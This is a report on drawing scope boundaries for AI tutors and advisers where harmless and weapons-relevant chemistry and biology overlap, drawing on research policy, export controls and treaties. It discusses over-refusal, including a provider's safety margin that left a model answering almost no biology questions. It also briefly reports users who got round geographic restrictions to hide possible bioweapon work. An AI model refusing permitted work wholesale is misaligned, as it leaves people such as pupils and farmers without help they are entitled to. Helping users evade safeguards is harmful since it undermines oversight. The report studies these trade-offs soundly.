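# Drawing subject boundaries for AI systems when harmless and dangerous knowledge overlap

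## Why can a subject name not separate safe from dangerous knowledge?

An AI system that serves one subject needs a rule for which questions it will answer. The recurring examples in this report are a tutor for school chemistry, an adviser for farmers and a tutor for biology students. The easiest rule to write is the name of the subject, so that the chemistry tutor answers only chemistry questions. This rule excludes unrelated questions, such as those about football, but does little to exclude dangerous ones, because ordinary teaching, farming and medicine use the same concepts, and often the same words, as work on chemical and biological weapons.

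A pupil might ask the chemistry tutor why water companies can safely add chlorine, a poisonous gas, to drinking water. Another user might ask the same tutor how to release a harmful amount of it. Both questions are about chemistry, and both concern chlorine's toxicity. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, lists chlorine among the choking agents, which injure the lungs. But a tutor that blocked the phrase "chemical weapon" would also block homework from the OPCW's own teaching material. *Complementary OPCW Education and Outreach Resources* describes a module that introduces high-school students to chemical weapons, the treaty and ethics in science. The website *Multiple Uses of Chemicals*, a joint project of the OPCW and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry,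 takes students through examples that range from medicines and solvents to weapons.

In farming, safe and dangerous knowledge overlap in the subject of insecticides. In a US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry course for doctors, Auf Der Heide describes cholinesterase inhibitors as a class of compounds that includes both nerve agents and certain insecticides. CDC's *Part 4* of the same course adds some pharmaceuticals. All of them interfere with an enzyme that clears away a chemical signal between nerves. A farmer who asks how long to keep children out of a sprayed field and someone who wants to poison a neighbour are both asking about the effects of that interference.

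OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives two examples relevant to the biology tutor. In one, a user asks whether the US government regulates the Ebola virus as a "select agent", and the model should answer that it does, in the top tier. In the other, a user asks how to turn a tiny sample of a pathogen into a larger one, and the model should decline. The frightening name is in the harmless question. Biology students also grow microbes from small samples all the time, using yeast and harmless bacteria.

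*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on dangerous knowledge in language models, argues that keyword rules do not separate hazardous from benign knowledge because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. The shared causal structures are the main difficulty. A doctor who treats nerve-agent poisoning has to know how the poison harms the patient, because treatment means interrupting that process.

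### Who sets the rule, and what it has to judge

A product of this kind usually involves two organisations. The provider trains and serves the model, and the deployer builds a product on that model and offers it to users. The deployer might be a school publisher or an agricultural charity. Under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a body that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name is a provider of that system. It is a "downstream provider" if the system integrates a model, even one from another company. A school publisher that is called a deployer in everyday usage may therefore be a provider in law.

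A product's topical domain is the subject area it exists to serve. Its scope boundary is the rule for which requests it answers, limits, passes on or declines. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a farm adviser for Bengali speakers that shows its users four kinds of decision. If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming the crop, it asks which crop. It asks for confirmation when the text and the photograph point to different crops. It refers certain high-risk requests instead of answering them, and it removes from its draft answers any dosage that official research evidence does not support.

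Knowledge is dual-use when people can use it for both good and harm. Taken literally, that covers nearly all knowledge, so a practical definition has to be narrower. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond when users want to get around unjust or absurd rules, counts knowledge as dual-use only if someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different context.

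Uplift is the help a system gives toward a harmful end beyond what the person could get without it, so measuring it depends on what else the person is assumed to have. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, describes significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for how models handle requests for information, uses a lower threshold. An answer fails if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it, even if a library has the same information. An answer that gives a published method could therefore provide no significant uplift by Anthropic's standard and still fail the benchmark.

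Actionable detail is specific enough to let someone carry out a task, not just understand it. In OpenAI's example, the model may give a general overview of an illegal drug, its components and its dangers, but not a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations.

### How a classifier applies the rule, and how it errs

No human reads each question before the system answers it, so providers rely heavily on classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns text to a category, such as chemistry or not chemistry, or dangerous or not dangerous. Developers usually train it on correctly labeled examples. It then scores each new request, and the system blocks the request if the score passes a threshold the developers chose.

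A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, such as the farmer's question about the sprayed field. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Lowering the threshold for blocking stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier, or a better statement of what it should look for, reduces both errors at once.

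The two errors also differ in how much harm they can do. A blocked farmer is annoyed and perhaps loses part of a crop, while one missed request could in the worst case contribute to a weapon. A provider may therefore deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and at the launch of Claude Fable 5 it made the margin so wide that the model answered almost no biology questions.

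### Steps that look harmful and are necessary

A classifier judges a request, which is often one step in a longer project. Anthropic gives two examples of why this matters. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They also isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in humans to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

With the vaccine, the dangerous step is a means to protection, because scientists cannot make the vaccine without handling what causes the disease. With captopril, the dangerous property is also the useful one, because an effect that can kill someone with normal blood pressure is, under control, what a patient with hypertension needs. In both cases the laboratory step is the same whoever takes it, so examining it closely would not reveal whether its purpose was medical.

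Anthropic uses these examples to explain its caution, since a malicious researcher can present dangerous work as ordinary research. The examples also show that caution can block useful work, because a system that declined to help with any cultured pathogen or purified toxin would have declined to help the people who made the vaccine and the drug.

### Five grounds for drawing a line

A boundary can be based on the subject, the listed material or organism, the level of detail, the purpose, or the person asking. Real boundaries usually combine several of these because each one alone leaves out something important.

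Subject is the easiest basis for refusing a question, because deciding that a question belongs to virology takes no judgement about danger. A provider that fears the worst can block the whole field at once. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals in biology, describes developers as split between refusing broad categories like this and taking a more permissive approach. But a subject name doesn't distinguish the harmless questions within a field from the dangerous ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse more narrowly, argues that what matters is which subset of a topic conflicts with the deployer's policy. Its example is political content, some of which is harmful but much of which is not.

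A list of materials or organisms is more exact, and two people who apply it will mostly agree. It need not name every item, because related items can be grouped. The OPCW groups related chemicals into families, which extends control to substances that nobody has listed individually. But whether a question names a listed item is weak evidence of whether it is dangerous. The question about Ebola names a top-tier organism and is harmless. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's three schedules, but it is a chemical weapon when somebody uses it as one. A user can also describe a substance without naming it.

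Within a single subject, the risk of an answer also depends on its level of detail. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that answers to dual-use requests from the general public should, by default, give high-level insight that supports expert understanding but omit enough detail to prevent misuse by a novice. Similarly, an answer passes in *WildSEEK* only if a bad actor would still have to supply all the key implementation steps. An incomplete answer can still fail, because naming a specific method may greatly narrow the search. Limiting detail suits a school tutor, whose pupils need to know why a reaction happens but seldom need a protocol for carrying it out.

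In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) describe work at Digital Green, which runs a farm advisory service, and treat vague answers as a defect. "Apply fertilizer appropriately" is no use to a farmer, who needs the kilograms per hectare and the number of days after transplanting. When they generated extra training data, they discarded facts that a farmer could not directly act on. The level of detail shows how much an answer enables someone to do, but a precise dose may be all that makes the answer useful or all that makes it dangerous. In *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026), experts therefore score actionability and safety separately, each from 1 to 5.

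Purpose is closest to what people care about, and the chemical weapons treaty uses it to define a weapon. A toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder has it for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule. The OPCW calls this the general purpose criterion. Inspectors can check a claim of peaceful purpose because the type and quantity of the chemical must fit it, but an AI system often has only the user's word. OpenAI accepts this limitation in a minor case. Its models should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, although a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI regards that as misuse by a person, which its usage policies should deal with, and considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that might have a bad use.

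According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off a group of users in 2026 without knowing whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. It had evidence of concealment, because they had got round geographic restrictions and taken steps to obscure the purpose of their work. KEYT, a local news outlet, quotes Anthropic's warning that beneficial uses of biology can give bad actors "plausible deniability". So even a company that can study use over time may have to infer a user's purpose from the behaviour surrounding a question.

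Checking who is asking, for example by verifying their employer or institution, replaces some of that guesswork with evidence. Giving verified users looser limits is usually called trusted access. OpenAI was developing such arrangements for vetted institutions in 2025, and Anthropic now has a verification programme for life scientists. A credential shows that someone has an ordinary reason to work in a field, but not what a particular request is for. Checking credentials also does little for people with good reasons but no laboratory affiliation, including most pupils and smallholders.

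### Off topic is different from harmful

A deployer usually wants a scope boundary to keep the product to its job and to prevent it from helping anyone do serious harm. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) call the first goal operational safety, meaning that a system accepts and refuses the right requests for its assigned purpose. They place it within the provider's general safety rules, because a deployer narrows what a general-purpose model would answer.

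To test whether assistants stay on topic, Lei and colleagues set up 21 single-purpose assistants on each model and asked them factual exam questions from unrelated fields. The questions were harmless, but the assistants should still have declined them, and many did not. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this failure is a warning about its other guardrails. The argument has some force, since a deployer relies on its instructions in both cases. But providers train their models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, not to keep one publisher's tutor from discussing history. A model could easily be bad at staying on topic and good at refusing weapons questions, or the reverse.

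Farming advice shows how easily off-topic requests get mixed with dangerous ones. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), a Bengali benchmark for farming questions, sorts the requests that a model should refuse into 12 categories. Some involve danger, such as the misuse of chemicals or a dosage request without enough context. Others are outside the model's job, such as questions about loans, land disputes or livestock health. A few are ordinary farming questions that lack a necessary detail, such as a request for a treatment that doesn't name the crop. Refusing a loan question wastes a little of the farmer's time, and answering it badly costs the farmer some money. A request for an overdose of a restricted pesticide is more dangerous, but it is about farming, so a subject filter would allow it.

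The same list places questions about human health and poisoning outside the adviser's scope and rates them severe, which is reasonable for a system that knows about crops. But a farmer who feels ill after spraying needs a referral to emergency care. If the system replies only that it discusses crops, it follows the boundary as written and may harm the farmer.

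## How does research policy decide which biology needs oversight?

Governments had to separate ordinary biology from dangerous biology long before AI systems could answer questions about either. The United States has done this mainly by attaching conditions to research funding. For years its rules started from a list of organisms, one of the grounds described above, and also considered what an experiment would do to the organism.

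### The seven experiments of concern

The definitions go back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The book is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee that wrote it.

The committee could not define the research that needed oversight by subject, because most experiments on disease-causing microbes are meant to find out what makes them cause disease. A rule against studying virulence would have stopped nearly all of that work, including much of the search for vaccines. The committee concluded that nobody could state the difference between legitimate and prohibited research in advance "in categorical terms", or confirm it "by remote observation".

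It therefore proposed a trigger for review, not a ban. In the National Academies' list, the seven "experiments of concern" are those that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which hosts a pathogen infects
- help an agent evade diagnosis or detection
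- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

These categories are defined by an experiment's result, not by its organism or field of study. The Fink committee proposed that a scientist planning such an experiment declare it to the local biosafety committee, which many institutions already had for genetic engineering. That committee would weigh the benefits against the dangers and pass difficult cases to a national committee. The process would apply no matter who funded the research.

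The committee also excluded from the system the elementary microbiology that a biology tutor teaches. High-school and first-year college courses teach people to grow microbes, and the procedures for harmful bacteria differ from those for harmless ones mainly in the safety precautions. The committee thought it impractical to control everyone with that training.

The government adopted a narrower version eight years later. The U.S. Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012), released during a dispute over publishing bird flu research, set up regular review of federal research with certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins. It covers 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiments, according to HHS, the US health department. The U.S. Government (2014) then made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such work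 themselves. The seven categories were close to the Fink committee's but did not include a separate class for weaponization. They included making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent, according to the University of South Florida's *Safety & Security* page.

### Three questions, applied to three requests

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, a project was "dual use research of concern" only if reviewers answered yes to three questions. Does the project use an agent or toxin on the list? Can reviewers expect the experiment to produce one of the seven effects? Can they reasonably anticipate that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences?

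Each question is harder to answer than the last. A scientist can answer the question about the agent by checking a list. Answering the one about the effect requires knowledge of the experiment, and answering the one about misuse requires predicting what other people might do. The words "directly" and "reasonably" limit that prediction, since almost any finding in biology could contribute to harm through a long enough chain of further discoveries.

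Suppose a student asks the biology tutor how vaccines produce immunity and why some viruses escape it. The test doesn't apply, because the student has no virus and proposes no experiment. A keyword filter could still flag a good answer for two reasons: it may name a virus on the list, and escape from immunity is close to one of the seven effects.

The student might instead want a summary of a published paper in which scientists made a listed agent resistant to a drug. That experiment meets the conditions about agent and effect, and a committee may have reviewed it before it began. The summary is not an experiment, and the policies put no duty on the person writing it. If a tutor applied the question about misuse anyway, the answer would depend on the level of detail. A summary could explain what the scientists found and why it matters to doctors, or how to repeat the procedure. The agent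 and the effect are the same in both versions, so they do not help the tutor choose between them.

The rules exist for plans such as altering a listed agent, but not every alteration is a problem. A project that should weaken the agent for use in a vaccine falls outside the definition if nobody expects any of the seven effects. If the alteration would make the agent spread more easily, reviewers go on to consider whether the work could be misused. Under the 2014 policy, a finding that it could be misused led to measures to reduce the risk, but not necessarily to refusal.

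### The rule in force since July 2026

The 2024 policy kept this three-part test as its Category 1, with a longer list of agents and nine effects instead of seven. Category 2 covered work that scientists could expect to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, roughly one that spreads more easily or causes more severe disease in people than the original. Under the U.S. Government's guidance for that policy, a department-level panel would give Category 2 projects a further review. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health quotes supporters who called the policy the "clearest set of rules in the world" for such science but regretted that it covered only government-funded research and wanted rules for AI tools as well.

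According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That same month, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. The order mainly targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which Stanford University's *Dual Use Research of Concern* page, following the order, defines as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or to spread. The University of Maine told its researchers that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had ended its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and had suspended the rest. Reason (2025) reported that the replacement policy missed its deadlines.

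The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on July 20, 2026, and is the rule in force as of December 2026. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024, along with 2017 guidance on pandemic pathogens. The government describes the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin now counts as a biological agent if it can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or materials, or damage natural resources. The policy covers nearly the same seven effects as the 2014 version, but the one about recreating an extinct agent no longer refers to a list.

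Research falls under the ban on federal funding if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these effects, and could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that only has the potential to do so may receive money after an independent board has reviewed it. "Potential" means that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

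The policy still doesn't cover the lesson on immunity or the summary of a paper, because neither is research. The plan to alter an agent now gets the same scrutiny whether or not the agent is on any list. That scrutiny can lead to a ban on funding, where previously it led to a plan for managing the risk.

Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even if it uses software to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes a plan to make them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government alluded to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous projects, and promised an interagency group to follow developments.

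Much of the system is still missing. Agencies had 90 days to set up the review board and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to institutions. By early December, no guidance appeared to be public. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

Even when complete, the policy will work mainly through conditions on funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) identifies no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, and private research is mostly outside the rules. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer agents on a set list.

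*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research. The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for responsible use of the life sciences is advisory. It offers principles and tools that governments, institutions and publishers can adapt, and leaves them to decide which experiments need review.

### What lists miss and what effects leave open

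A list misses dangers that come from something not on it. None of the 15 agents in the 2012 policy was a coronavirus. *Dual-Use Research*, an archived guidance page for scientists, warned that an agent outside the government's select-agent list could very possibly raise dual-use concerns too.

Defenders of lists can reply that governments can update them, as the US did in 2024. Lists also produce agreement, which matters when thousands of laboratories have to apply a rule to themselves. This reply is good for organisms that experts already worry about, but poor for a harmless microbe that an experiment makes dangerous, which was one of the seven cases the Fink committee included.

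Effect-based criteria cover that case, but read literally they also cover much ordinary work. Molecular biologists routinely give laboratory bacteria resistance to an antibiotic so they can pick out the cells that took up a new gene. The National Research Council observed in 2004 that even high-school students routinely did experiments with recombinant DNA. Under the 2026 policy, an experiment of this kind is exempt only if the strain cannot cause harm or if nobody expects significant consequences for society, and someone has to judge whether either condition is met.

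Scientists have objected to how much the policy leaves open. The American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's categories are broad, and that shutting down the research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, warns in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

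By contrast, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but its clarity is doubtful because its central terms depend on what experts would expect and on what counts as a significant consequence.

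Institutions can make judgement more consistent. Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, an institution that proposes potentially dangerous work needs a review panel of at least five people with relevant expertise. The national board must report publicly on its recommendations each year, and it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not covered. Over time, this could produce decided cases that scientists can learn from. The policy is too new to have done this, and the precedent suggests that hard cases may not reach the experts. According to Reason, the health department panel that was supposed to vet the riskiest experiments after 2017 reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of those.

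The old policy combined a list of agents with a set of effects, so reviewers had to make difficult judgements about only a small number of agents. The new policy gives up this advantage, but reviewers under the old policy never looked at agents outside the list.

### Checks at the point of publication

Scientists may present results at a conference before submitting a paper, but publication spreads them furthest. The Fink committee saw that removing details from a paper's methods section prevents other scientists from checking the work, but printing them may help a weapons program. It recommended that journals voluntarily review papers that pose this risk, and it supported a 1985 presidential directive that leaves fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. The committee feared that a vague category of "sensitive but unclassified" research would harm biodefense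 more than the occasional risky paper would.

The 2026 policy adds little at this stage. Authors must describe their precautions and any review if a journal asks them to identify covered research. Editors "could consider" a stricter review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work.

Sharma and colleagues describe the existing checks as weak. Between 2017 and 2019, journals piloted a reporting framework with a free-text box for disclosing oversight, but it did not capture how anyone had assessed the risk. Authors can also avoid a strict journal by posting a preprint, a version released before peer review, on a server with looser rules.

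To see how much sensitive material gets through, Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They searched these for keywords from the 2024 US policy and from the export-control lists of the Australia Group, an association of governments, and found 2,361 matches. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and 232 averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. If the remaining matches were similar, the matches scoring that high would make up about 1% of all the preprints.

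The result can't be read as a count of dangerous papers, because one flagged preprint addressed an ordinary public-health question, how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species, and human experts did not check the results on a large scale. The result also depends heavily on the model. An open-weight model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. The paper also uses different names for the same two criteria in different places, so it is hard to tell which effects were most common.

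The scores are more useful as evidence of how consistently a model can apply criteria like these. GPT-4.1 scored each abstract three times, and its agreement with itself was below 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, on all 17 criteria. Agreement was highest on whether the work made an agent more harmful (0.797) and lowest on whether an abstract disclosed synthesis routes (0.33) or details of weaponization (0.40). Such details are presumably rare in abstracts, which can lower this statistic, but they also determine whether a summary is dangerous.

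Sharma and colleagues suggest, among other measures, that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to authenticated researchers. Controlled-access databases of human genomes already work similarly.

### What an AI tutor does not have

All of these rules are designed for research projects, so the reviewers have a written plan, a named scientist and an institution that can lose its funding for up to five years. The national board has about 90 days to reach a recommendation. If the work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. An AI tutor has only a question and a few seconds to answer it, and it usually can't tell whether the user has a laboratory or is revising for an exam.

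Meeting the criteria also has different consequences in research policy than in an AI tutor. Until 2026, it normally started a discussion between a scientist and a committee, and the Fink committee expected local panels to clear most projects or refer them for further thought. When a tutor refuses a question, there is often no further review. A company that used the seven effects as a list of forbidden topics would turn a trigger for review into a ban, and its tutor would refuse the lesson on immunity.

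A company can still use the effects by treating them as outcomes a user might want to bring about. A system can often distinguish, from the text alone, a question about why some bacteria resist antibiotics from a request for help making a particular strain resistant. It is much harder to tell whether the person making that request works on new drugs.

Anthropic's difficulty in judging users' purposes, described above, is an example of this problem. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August the company disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that safe access would need evidence about users' accounts and institutions, which grant reviewers have before they read a proposal.

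## How do export controls and weapons treaties leave room for teaching?

Conditions on research funding bind only the scientists who accept it, but export controls apply to anyone who sends a controlled item abroad, and those items can include knowledge. Governments therefore had to define which knowledge the controls covered, without making it illegal to teach chemistry to foreign students.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main US rules for dual-use items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules rely largely on a list of items, and companies need a licence to send many of these to certain countries or buyers.

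### Which knowledge counts as technology

*Part 772* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, maintain or repair an item. It can take the form of a blueprint, a formula, a manual or a spoken remark. Because the definition always refers to an item, a whole subject such as chemistry can't be technology in this sense.

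Making a listed chemical takes much of what a chemistry course teaches, such as how to weigh, heat and purify substances. The definition of "required" leaves this general knowledge uncontrolled. Technology is required for a controlled item only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item under control.

BIS explains this with a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. Technologies A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E takes the product past 400. The manufacturer uses all five to make the controlled product, but only D and E are "required" for it.

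A tutor using this test would ignore what weapons chemistry shares with ordinary chemistry and look at what is specific to the weapon. The test resembles uplift, but uplift depends on what the person could find elsewhere, while "required" depends on what makers of uncontrolled products also need. A trade secret that serves only ordinary products is therefore not required technology, but a well-known fact specific to a weapon could be.

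The test works best when an entry has a numerical threshold, and many entries have none. Military aircraft are controlled because they are "for military use", and according to BIS any technology peculiar to that use counts, however minor. Entries for listed viruses have no threshold either. General instruction in growing viruses would presumably be uncontrolled, like A, B and C, but whoever applies the rule needs to know enough virology to recognise the equivalent of D and E.

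The definitions are more helpful to the farm adviser. Aflatoxins, which moulds leave in stored maize and groundnuts, are on the international control lists. But the EAR defines a toxin as a deliberately isolated preparation and excludes toxins that merely contaminate crops or food, so advice on keeping grain dry does not concern a controlled item.

### What the US rules leave free

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* may still exclude technology that passes the "required" test from export controls. The broadest exclusion covers published information. Unclassified technology counts as published, however dangerous it is, once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in an open library, on a public website or through a subscription that anyone can buy. A separate exclusion covers printed books, along with items such as sheet music.

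The exclusion for fundamental research covers results that scientists intend to publish. The research must be of a kind whose results scientists ordinarily share broadly, and they must not have accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national-security reasons. If a laboratory later decides to withhold a result, the result can become subject to the regulations, even if the laboratory withheld it because it looked dangerous. However, BIS still applies the exclusion to research that goes through voluntary government review before publication, if the scientists release it in the form the review allows.

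In one line, the regulations exclude information that an academic institution releases by instruction in a catalog course, meaning one in its published list of courses, or in the associated teaching laboratory. A university lecturer can rely on this exclusion when teaching foreign students. A school publisher's AI tutor probably can't, because a chat is not a catalog course and a publisher is not an academic institution. The exclusion seldom matters for the tutor, though, because what it teaches is in textbooks and so counts as published.

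Export controls still cover some published material. Files for making a firearm remain controlled even after someone posts them on the internet, if they are ready to load into a machine tool or a 3D printer. Encryption source code is exempt in a printed book but can remain controlled in electronic form. In both cases, the controlled version may contain the same information as an uncontrolled one, but it leaves the recipient less work to do.

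The EAR also cover certain activities of US persons that relate to the spread of chemical or biological weapons, separately from the rules about items. Someone who knowingly coached a weapons programme using only library books probably couldn't argue in defence that the books were public.

The definitions and exclusions above were in force in August 2026. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended both parts of the regulations. The amendments are mainly meant to stop companies based in countries of concern from using advanced chips through data centers elsewhere, and the summary mentions no change for teaching or publication.

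### The European exemptions

The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research from its controls on technology. *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB, reports that a newer edition of the list came out on November 19, 2026.

*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for researchers, defines the terms. Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restrictions on further dissemination, other than copyright. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

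The European public-domain exemption is close to the American one for published information. The research exemptions differ more than their names suggest, because the American one depends on whether the results will be shared openly, while the European one depends on the aim of the research. If a study of how to improve a vaccine will be published in full, it easily meets the US definition, but it might not meet the European one, because a better vaccine is a practical aim.

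Some institutions make the European test more concrete with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven products). Under Aalto University's *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)*, results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic research, levels 3 and 4 are decided case by case, and anything higher does not count. The scale helps with a new sensor or battery, but it is less clear what level a finding about a virus has, since nobody is developing the virus into a product.

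The EU has no separate exemption for teaching, so lecturers and AI tutors depend mostly on their material being public. Under EU law, exporting includes making technology available electronically, or describing it over the telephone, to someone outside the customs territory. An AI tutor hosted in Finland therefore sends information out of the territory when it answers a pupil in Norway. It needs no licence for ordinary lessons, because they contain nothing that is both controlled and unpublished.

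The Commission tells researchers that much of their work falls outside the controls, often because it is unrelated to any listed item or isn't responsible for the performance that gets the item listed. But "catch-all" provisions can require a licence for unlisted items, including those just below a technical threshold.

### Lists of items and a test of purpose

Many of the chemical and biological entries on these lists come from the Australia Group, which governments formed in 1985 after Iraq had bought materials for chemical weapons through ordinary trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security names 42 participating countries, which have agreed to harmonise their controls on certain precursor chemicals, biological agents, manufacturing equipment and related technology. The group is not based on a treaty, and each country enforces the lists through its own law.

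A customs officer can apply such a list without guessing at anyone's intentions, because the name of the chemical or the size of the vessel shows that the exporter needs a licence. Officials then consider who the buyer is and what they want it for. A vaccine factory may need listed equipment and usually gets it. Like the seven effects in US research policy, the lists start a review rather than forbid topics.

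The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead defines chemical weapons by purpose, through the general purpose criterion described above. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and "other peaceful purposes", as well as law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. They easily cover ordinary teaching.

Under a ban on listed chemicals alone, a newly invented poison would be a legal weapon until governments amended the treaty. The nerve agent used to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018 belonged to a family, known as Novichok, that was not then on the treaty's schedules. Member states added such agents in 2019, but poisoning people with one already counted as using a chemical weapon because the treaty defines weapons by purpose.

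The Convention has schedules because no inspectorate could examine the intentions of every company that handles a toxic chemical. The schedules list certain chemicals for declarations and routine checks, but they do not define what a weapon is. Schedule 1 has the tightest limits and contains chemicals with little peaceful use and a history as weapons, or close to it. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts.

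The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no schedules and no inspectorate. Governments have argued for decades about how to verify compliance. A purpose test alone is the right rule, but it is hard to check whether people are following it.

Neither treaty contains a list of forbidden knowledge. The Chemical Weapons Convention does prohibit states from assisting anyone, "in any way", to do what it bans, and requires them to make the same acts crimes for people on their territory. Advising someone who has announced a plan to use a nerve agent plainly counts as assistance, but a lesson on how nerve agents affect the body does not. In cases between these two, whether the treaty prohibits the help depends on evidence of intent.

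### The Dutch dispute over bird flu papers

A Dutch case seriously tested the European research exemption. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to the US journal *Science* on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had related work under review at *Nature*. A US advisory board first recommended that both journals leave out important details, but in March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions.

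The Dutch government separately objected that the manuscript contained controlled technology, because the virus was on the EU list, and that sending it to an American journal was an export. Erasmus applied for a licence under protest in April 2012 and received one within days, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus kept contesting the requirement because it would apply to later papers too.

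In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It held that the work had a practical aim and so was not basic scientific research, and it did not accept that the public-domain exemption covered the manuscript. The European Society for Virology asked the president of the European Commission for clarification. In July 2015, an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

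Both sides had a reasonable reading of the text. How a virus spreads is one of the most fundamental questions in virology, but the answer is also useful for surveillance and vaccine planning, and researchers routinely cite such uses in grant applications. The exemption depends on which aim is primary. The case produced no lasting answer on how to decide that, or on whether every paper about a listed pathogen needs a licence before it leaves the EU.

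The public-domain argument raised a problem of timing, because a manuscript on its way to a journal is not yet public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current definition of "published" includes manuscripts that authors send to journal editors or reviewers with the intention of making them public. The EU definition covers only material that is already available. Read literally, it could require a licence for a paper the day before publication but not the day after.

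A tutor summarising the two bird flu papers today transfers nothing that the EU still controls as technology, because both have been public since 2012.

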